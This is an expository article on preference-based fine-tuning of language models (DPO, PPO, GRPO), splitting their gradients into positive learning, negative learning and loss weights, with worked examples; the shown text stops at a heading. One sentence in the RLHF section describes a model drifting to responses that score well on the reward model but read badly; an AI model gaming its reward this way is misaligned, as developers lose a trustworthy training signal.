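# Positive learning, negative learning and loss reweighting in preference optimisation

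## How preference-based fine-tuning changes a language model

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods that adjust a language model using judgements of which responses are better. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers before using preferences. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT's release.

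The three most important methods here are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from 2024. PPO's inventors tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and others later applied it to text. Developers have used all three methods to train well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 with DPO and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO.

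### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which always sum to one. To write a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over actions is called a "policy", and the literature uses the term interchangeably with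 "model".

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

This is the log-likelihood of the response, where $T$ is the number of tokens. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-likelihood of about −69, or a probability of roughly $10^{-30}$. Any particular long response, even a good one, is very improbable, so the methods below compare log-likelihoods instead of raw probabilities.

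Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, a number that is lower when the model does better. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ controls the step's size.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developers collect prompts with good responses $y^+$ and minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, averaged over the collection. Every step makes the example responses more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, call this positive learning. The loss doesn't mark any response as bad, and someone has to produce the good ones. Much of the practical reason for using preferences is that people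 often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In the original method, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to the same prompt and a human annotator picks one. Today, another language model often replaces the annotator.

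The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

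When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, which DPO exploits. Standard RLHF trains a separate network, the reward model, to fit these probabilities by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the collected pairs.

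The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient approximation of human preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways in which real judgements violate it: preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and annotators differ from one another. The model gives each response a single score, which cannot represent either of these patterns.

Given a reward, the obvious next move is to train the model to earn as much of it as possible. Done without restraint this goes badly, because the reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it was trained on, and a model that strays far enough will find responses that score well and read terribly. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

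$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses that the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) justifies the penalty by the reward model's limited range, and also because it keeps responses varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

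### DPO: the reward disappears into the model

The method of Rafailov and colleagues starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms leaves, for each prompt, $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on the model being trained. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to reward. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses with rewards 1 and 0, then $\beta = 1$ gives a split of 73 to 27, while $\beta = 0.1$ puts over 99.99%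 on the better one.

The trouble is that $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of two language models. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the pairs by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

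$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Lambda(y^+) - \beta\,\Lambda(y^-)\big)\Big], \qquad \Lambda(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\Lambda(y)$ is the response's log-ratio to the reference model. Each term inside the sigmoid, $\beta$ times a log-ratio, is that response's implicit reward. The margin is the difference between the two log-ratios, without the $\beta$. It measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss is then $-\log \sigma(\beta \cdot \text{margin})$, averaged over pairs. Training normally starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss depends only on the margin, which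 can grow because the preferred response became more likely, or because both responses became less likely and the rejected one fell further.

In this loss, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, because a smaller margin is enough to account for the same preference. To assign 95% probability to the annotator's choice, the model needs a margin of about 29 when $\beta = 0.1$ but only about 6 when $\beta = 0.5$.

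However, the KL guarantee holds only at the optimal solution. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO does not enforce the constraint during training, and they say this is why it overfits more easily than PPO. (A model overfits when it fits the particulars of its training examples at the expense of performance on new ones.) Their explanation is plausible because most datasets record one verdict per pair, and when a verdict never varies, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite margin.

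In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Lambert reports that several later studies, including some that held the data fixed across methods, found DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning. DPO remains popular because it is much simpler, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

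### PPO: learning from the model's own samples

PPO keeps the reward model and samples responses during training. In each round, the current model writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and a separate network, the critic, estimates the remaining expected reward at each token. The algorithm uses these to compute an advantage $A_t$ for every token, which measures how much better that token did than was expected at that point. The usual language-model setup includes the KL penalty in the reward. It subtracts $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio to the reference model at every token, and adds the reward model's score only at the last one. Shen and colleagues count four models in use at once (the model in training, the critic, the reward model and the reference), which partly explains DPO's appeal.

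The basic update raises the log-probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. Sampling is expensive, though, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio $\rho_t$, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model that did the sampling. (This is not the reference model. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is at most a few steps out of date, whereas $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ usually dates from before the reinforcement learning began.) The objective that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to maximise is

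$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The clip function limits the ratio to a range around 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Because of the minimum, clipping applies only when the probability has moved in the direction the advantage favours. If a token with positive advantage has become less likely, with a ratio of 0.7 for example, the gradient that raises its probability still applies in full.

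Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with the alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, which is worse than random. These results come from small networks controlling simulated bodies, so they are weak evidence about text models, but PPO has its form because it was designed to guard against oversized updates.

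Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further but doesn't prevent the movement, although descriptions of it often suggest otherwise. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, neither the probability ratio nor the KL divergence has a hard limit. An update driven by other tokens can still move a clipped token's ratio well outside the clipping range.

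### GRPO: a group of answers in place of the critic

The critic is typically about as large as the model it assists, and it has an awkward job, since it must predict value at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, drops it. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, each gets a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of a response is its reward relative to its group:

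$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets this same number. The rest is PPO's clipped objective, averaged over tokens and then over the group, with the KL penalty moved out of the reward and into the objective:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} C_i\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad C_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)$$

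Here $C_i$ is the clipped objective for response $i$, and $|y_i|$ is that response's length in tokens.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem, each with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

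*DeepSeekMath* applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter model, with 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The trained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It outperformed the model it started from on every benchmark in the paper, including those outside its training questions. The model received a single update after each round of sampling. If this is literally true, every ratio is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect.

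In that work, a trained reward model supplied the scores. Reasoning models now commonly learn from automatic checks of correctness, and Lambert notes that many projects of this kind switch off the KL penalty. No one states a preference in such training, but the update still favours some responses to a prompt over others, so it belongs alongside DPO.

### Where the data come from, and how varied the answers stay

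PPO and GRPO train on-policy, meaning on responses that the model generated at or very near its current state. Standard DPO is off-policy because it trains on pairs of responses that were fixed before training started and came from an earlier version of the model or a different model.

The choice between on-policy and off-policy data can matter a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that fine-tunes only on correct responses. One version took the responses from the initial model, and the other took them from the model as it was being trained. The two performed similarly early on, when the model in training was still much like the initial one, but the on-policy version did clearly better later. Off-policy data can also work well. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models, were trained on preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected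 responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, on the theory that the contrast between the paired responses matters more than which models wrote them.

On-policy training carries its own risk, because a model can only learn from what it samples. Entropy, $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$ over the possible next tokens, measures how spread out the model's choices are. The three-token example above has an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens, and a model that is certain of its next token has an entropy of zero. Exploration means trying responses the model doesn't currently favour, some of which may be better. As entropy falls, the model explores less. Schulman and colleagues therefore included an optional entropy bonus in PPO's objective.

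Researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, to check whether a model can still solve a wide range of problems. A model that always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a lower pass@1 but a pass@10 of about 97%. Training that raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger $k$ has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

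Scores like these describe a finished model but don't explain how training produced it. In DPO, PPO and GRPO, a single gradient step makes some responses more likely and others less likely, by amounts that vary between examples. Tracking likelihoods during training doesn't separate these effects because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a change in likelihood reflects all of them together. When such training works, it is therefore unclear what each part of the update contributed.

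## Splitting the update into positive learning, negative learning and a weight

Likelihoods mix these effects together, but gradients don't have to, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Take DPO first, with a single preference pair. Writing $m$ for the margin, the pair's loss is $\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$. Grouping the margin's terms by model gives

$$m = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

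Differentiating it takes three steps:

- The sigmoid satisfies $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, so the derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$.
- Here $u = \beta m$, so the chain rule multiplies this by $\beta\,\nabla_\theta m$.
- The reference model doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the second bracket contributes nothing to $\nabla_\theta m$.

The result is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\,\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}_{w}\,\big[g^+ - g^-\big]$$

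Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues give the same gradient. (Anyone checking it against their appendix should know that the derivation there swaps the preferred and rejected responses. The version in the main text has the right signs.)

Each gradient descent step adds two terms to the parameters. The first, $\eta w \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, makes the preferred response more likely and is called positive learning. The second, $-\eta w \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, makes the rejected response less likely and is called negative learning. The DPO weight $w$ lies between 0 and $\beta$. It starts at $\beta/2$, when the margin is zero, and is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly.

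Loss reweighting multiplies a pair's push by $w$, which changes the strength of that push but not its direction. Over a batch, the weights do affect the direction of the total step, because they determine how much each pair contributes to it. Wang and colleagues show that training with fixed weights amounts to training on a different dataset, in which the heavily weighted examples occur more often.

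### One pair, worked through

Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the log-probabilities of one pair are as follows:

| | Reference model | Current model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −40 | −41 | −1 |
| Rejected response | −38 | −45 | −7 |

The margin is $-1 - (-7) = 6$, so the weight is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.6)$, or about 0.035, down from 0.05 at the start of training. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44, so by DPO's own measure training is going well on this pair. The reference model assigned the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one, while the current model assigns the preferred response about 55 times the probability of the rejected one.

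Yet the preferred response's probability has fallen to 37% of what it was. The margin, the loss and the weight would all be the same if its log-probability had risen by 3 and the rejected response's had fallen by 3. The gradient still pushes the preferred response up, with weight 0.035, but the negative learning on this pair or the effects of other pairs must have outweighed that push so far.

Positive and negative learning can also cancel. If both responses open with the same ten tokens, the gradients for those tokens are identical, because the prompt and preceding text are the same, and the subtraction removes them. Both parts are then sizeable on those tokens, but the pair's update there is zero, so the size of either part alone is a poor guide to how much the model changes.

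### Why the weight counts as a constant

To study the parts separately, Wang and colleagues rewrite DPO as a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}^+ = -\,\bar{w}\,\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}^- = \bar{w}\,\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

The bar means that the software computes $w$ from the current model, then treats it as a constant when differentiating (programmers call this "detaching" it). The software recomputes $w$ at each step.

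Without the bar, the product rule would add a term for the change in $w$ itself, which DPO's gradient does not have. In the worked pair, this extra term would cut the push from 0.035 to about 0.026. The term is proportional to the gap between the two current log-probabilities, which is 4 here but can easily be 40 when the responses differ in length. With a gap of 40 and the same margin of 6, the extra term would reverse the update, lowering the preferred response's probability and raising the rejected one's.

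The rewritten form has the same gradient as the DPO loss but a different value. For the worked pair, its value is −0.14, while the DPO loss is 0.44. A plot of $\mathcal{L}^+ + \mathcal{L}^-$ during training therefore wouldn't show how the DPO loss changes, and only the gradients of the two terms are meaningful.

### PPO and GRPO: splitting by the sign of the advantage

PPO and GRPO have no labelled pairs, but every token has an advantage, and its sign does the same job. The gradient of the probability ratio $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, so a token contributes the following to the gradient of PPO's objective:

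$$c_t\,\rho_t\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $c_t$ is 0 if clipping has switched the token off and 1 otherwise. Tokens with $A_t > 0$ make up positive learning and tokens with $A_t < 0$ make up negative learning. The weight is what remains after taking out the sign, $w_t = c_t\,\rho_t\,|A_t|$. The split is exact, because PPO applies its clipping to each token separately and no token has two advantages.

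With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with an advantage of +2 has a weight of 2 when the model has just sampled it. The weight rises to 2.2 when the token has become 10% more likely and drops to zero past 20%. For a token with an advantage of −2, the weight falls to 1.8 when the token has become 10% less likely and drops to zero past 20%. But if other updates have made that token three times as likely, its weight is 6. Clipping caps the weight at $1.2\,|A_t|$ in positive learning but does not cap it in negative learning.

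GRPO works the same way, except that all the tokens in a response share one advantage and the objective divides by the response's length. Each response is therefore used entirely for positive learning or entirely for negative learning, whereas in PPO a response with a high reward can still contain tokens with negative advantage. Dividing by length gives each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth of the weight it would have in a wrong answer of 100 tokens.

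| Method | Positive learning raises | Negative learning lowers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | the preferred response | the rejected response | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, shared by both |
| PPO | tokens with positive advantage | tokens with negative advantage | $\rho_t \lvert A_t\rvert$, or 0 if clipped |
| GRPO | responses that beat their group's mean | responses below the mean | $\rho_{i,t} \lvert A_i\rvert / \lvert y_i\rvert$ per token, or 0 if clipped |

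In GRPO, the advantages within a group always sum to zero. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have a total advantage of 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 and the six wrong ones have a total of −3.46.

The KL penalty is harder to fit into this split. PPO includes it in the reward, where it can change the sign of a token's advantage. GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term, which raises and lowers probabilities but belongs to neither positive nor negative learning.

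### The sign depends on the baseline

An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. PPO gets its baseline from the critic, and GRPO uses the group mean. If three responses have rewards of 3, 5 and 10, an update that used these rewards directly would consist entirely of positive learning, because all three are positive. Subtracting their mean of 6 gives advantages of −3, −1 and +4, so the first two responses become examples of negative learning.

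On average, this makes no difference to the update. The proof, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in a few lines, rests on probabilities summing to one. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward changes the expected gradient by $-b$ times

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose the model has one logit for each of the three responses and chooses among them with equal probability. Raising the log-probability of a sampled response pushes its own logit up by 2/3 and the other two down by 1/3 each. With the raw rewards as weights, the average push on the worst response's logit is $(3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} - 5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} - 10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3})/3 = -1$. The centred rewards give the same average, $(-3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} - 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3})/3 =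 -1$. The worst response therefore becomes less likely even when every reward is positive, because raising the other two responses lowers its logit by more than its own reward raises it.

In this example, the baseline reduces the variance of the push on the first logit from about 5.0 to about 1.0. Reducing variance is the standard reason for using a baseline, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking a baseline for a penalty or an extra reward.

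In PPO and GRPO, the line between positive and negative learning is partly a convention, because it depends on the choice of baseline. Negative learning lowers the probability of responses that did worse than the baseline, which is the critic's estimate in PPO and the group mean in GRPO. A different baseline would classify different responses as negative, so any finding about negative learning in these methods is relative to the baseline used.

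The choice of baseline can still affect training, however. A training step uses only a handful of samples, and if the response with reward 3 is the only one in the batch, using the raw reward raises its probability, while using the centred reward lowers it. The proof also assumes that the samples come from the current model or that any difference is corrected exactly. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that adding a constant to every reward changes the expected gradient once an algorithm clips or truncates the probability ratio. In PPO, for example, suppose a one-token response with reward 5 has become 30% more likely since sampling. With a baseline of 6, its advantage is −1, and PPO applies the full update to lower its probability. With a baseline of 4, its advantage is +1, and clipping removes the update that would raise its probability.

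Some changes of baseline are harmless even in small batches. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which the proof doesn't strictly allow, and a stricter method compares each response with the mean of the others. For rewards of 3, 5 and 10 that gives −4.5, −1.5 and +6, which are the earlier numbers multiplied by 1.5. Han and Hu show that for a group of $G$ responses the two versions always differ by the factor $(G-1)/G$, so no response changes sign and an adjustment to the learning rate makes up the difference. (This applies to the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

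### Negative learning is not a small positive weight

Positive pushes of unequal strength can lower the probability of a bad response. When a model trains on its own fresh samples, negative learning is equivalent, in the average update, to giving bad examples little weight. This equivalence does not hold for a fixed dataset, as used in DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose the same three responses come from a fixed dataset in which each appears equally often, and the model initially finds all three equally likely. Weights of 3, 5 and 10 then produce the same first step as weights of −3, −1 and +4, but later steps differ. With the positive weights, training converges to probabilities proportional to the weights, at 17%, 28% and 56%. With the signed weights it never converges, and the probabilities of the first two responses head towards zero. A small positive weight trains the model to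 produce a response rarely, whereas a negative weight keeps pushing the response's probability down for as long as training lasts. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of analysing negative learning to the fact that the plain objective has no lower bound, since a log-probability can fall forever, and doesn't specify a response to move towards.

With a fixed dataset, the choice of baseline therefore determines how much negative learning to do. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning on samples from older or different models, treats the baseline this way. If correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, subtracting a baseline of −1 gives 2 and 0, which is the same as discarding the wrong answers. A baseline of −0.5 gives 1.5 and −0.5, so in a dataset with equal numbers of each, the correct answers carry three quarters of the total weight. The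 paper reports that choosing this balance carefully can improve accuracy.

In DPO, the annotator's preference determines which response gets the positive sign and which gets the negative, and the loss gives both equal weight. Because neither the signs nor the weights are left open to choice, the split is less arbitrary in this respect than in PPO or GRPO.

### The two parts of DPO share one weight

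In DPO, the weight depends on the margin between the two responses, so how strongly the update raises one response or lowers the other depends on both. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) compares DPO with two methods that weight good and bad examples separately. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ to supervised fine-tuning, where $p$ is the probability of the unwanted text, and ExMATE adds a penalty proportional to $p$. When their gradients are written in the same form as DPO's, both methods give the good example a constant weight of 1. The weight on the bad example is proportional to $p/(1-p)$ in unlikelihood training and to $p$ in ExMATE.

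In both of these methods, the update against the bad example shrinks as that example becomes unlikely, while the update towards the good one continues. In DPO, both updates shrink together. Tuan and Wang conclude that DPO stops raising the probability of the preferred response once the probability of the rejected one reaches zero, even if the preferred response is still unlikely.

The shared weight also makes it harder to learn what each part does by removing it. If the negative part of DPO is removed, the margin can grow only through the positive push and its side effects, so it will usually grow more slowly and the weight will stay higher for longer. In the worked pair, the fall in the rejected response added 7 to the margin, and the fall in the preferred one took away 1. If the rejected response had stayed at −38 with the preferred one still at −41, the margin would be −1 and the weight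 0.052 instead of 0.035. The experiment therefore removes negative learning but also strengthens positive learning, and either change could explain a difference in the final model.

One remedy would be to record the weights from a normal run and reuse them in the run with a part missing. Another is to measure both parts at the same checkpoint of a normal run, where they have the same weight by construction, as Wang and colleagues do with endpoint probing. PPO and GRPO have a similar problem, because removing negative learning changes the model, which changes the responses it samples next and therefore the baseline used to determine the signs.

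### Another way to take DPO apart

The sign split isn't the only exact decomposition of DPO. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, separate the part of the loss that uses the preference labels from the part that doesn't. For a single pair, their result comes down to an identity:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta m \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\big\|\, \sigma(\beta m)\big) \;+\; \log 2$$

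The first term, called the optimizer, rewards a larger margin at a constant rate. The second, the regularizer, is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\beta m)$. It is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin moves away in either direction. Swapping the labels would reverse the sign of the first term but not change the second.

In the worked pair, the optimizer pushes the two responses apart with a strength of 0.05 and the regularizer pushes them back together with a strength of about 0.015. The difference, 0.035, is the DPO weight. Both this split and the sign split describe the same gradient, but the sign split represents its fading as a shrinking multiplier, while this one represents it as a growing counterforce. The optimizer and the regularizer each act on both responses, and when the margin is positive the regularizer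 pushes the preferred response down. Positive learning in the sign split is therefore the net result of an upward push from the label and a smaller downward push that does not depend on the label.

The full theorem covers all the responses to a prompt, with comparisons between pairs drawn from the same source. The optimizer multiplies each response's log-probability by a score, equal to its average chance of beating another response minus one half. For example, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons scores +0.2. The scores average to zero.

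Guo and colleagues use their decomposition to explain how the preferred response can lose probability while the loss improves. DPO's loss doesn't change if the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fall by the same amount, a property they call likelihood underdetermination. They attribute this to DPO computing its regularizer only on the labelled pairs. The regularizer doesn't need labels, so it could be applied to every possible response, and it would then be zero only if the trained model matched the reference model exactly. There are far too many responses to sum over, so their method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

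In tests on Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, DPO's responses grew sharply longer during training while its win rate fell, whereas PRO's response length and win rate stayed steady. Results on Mistral-7B were more mixed. After tuning $\beta$ for each method, the pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0% against DPO's 19.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but the two were nearly level on the raw win rate in AlpacaEval 2, at 19.6% and 19.8%. The identity doesn't depend on these experiments. They support the narrower claim that DPO's loss constrains the overall level of the two likelihoods too loosely, and that constraining it more tightly often helps.

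## What raising or lowering one response does to the others

A model's probabilities sum to one, so when one response loses probability, others gain it. Which responses gain depends on the softmax and on the parameters that responses share, and the DPO loss doesn't determine it. The softmax's effect is easier to work out than that of the shared parameters.

### The softmax gradient

Take a single choice of token, with logits $z_v$ and probabilities $p_v$. The log-probability of token $y$ is $z_y - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and the derivative of the second term with respect to $z_v$ is just $p_v$. So

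$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } v = y \\ -\,p_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

A positive step of size $\eta$ on token $y$ raises its logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and lowers the logit of every other token $v$ by $\eta p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of $v$. A negative step reverses the sign of each change, so the logits of the other tokens rise, and those of the tokens that were already likely rise the most.

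Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the step size is 1. Pushing A down changes the logits by −0.40, +0.30, +0.08 and +0.02. Pushing D down changes them by +0.60, +0.30, +0.08 and −0.98. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its change, then rescaling so that they sum to one, gives the new distribution:

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
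| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Push A down | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.03 |
| Push D down | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.79 |
| Push A up | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Push D up | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.16 |

The same rule flattens the distribution when it pushes down a likely token and sharpens it when it pushes down an unlikely one. In the third row, B's logit went up but its probability went down, because A's logit went up by more. A's probability rose by about 0.087, and only 0.015 of that came from D. The rest came from B and C, which no one had marked as bad.

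For very small steps there is a simple test of who gains. When a negative step hits token $y$, another token $v$ becomes likelier only if

$$p_v > \sum_u p_u^2 - p_y$$

The sum of squares here is 0.457. Pushing down D sets the bar at 0.437, which only A clears. Pushing down A sets it below zero, so every other token gains. The bar is highest when the distribution is peaked and the rejected token is already unlikely. (This is also why negative learning can either preserve or destroy variety in reinforcement-style training, which a later section takes up.)

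Positive learning pushes a token's probability towards 1. Its loss, $-\log p_y$, can't fall below zero, and the push, $1-p_y$, fades as the probability approaches 1. In negative learning, the push grows as the probability falls, from 0.40 at a probability of 0.60 to 0.98 at 0.02, and the objective has no lower bound or target at which to stop. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* that if training keeps reusing the same negative example at constant strength, the example's probability eventually falls exponentially.

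### The squeezing effect

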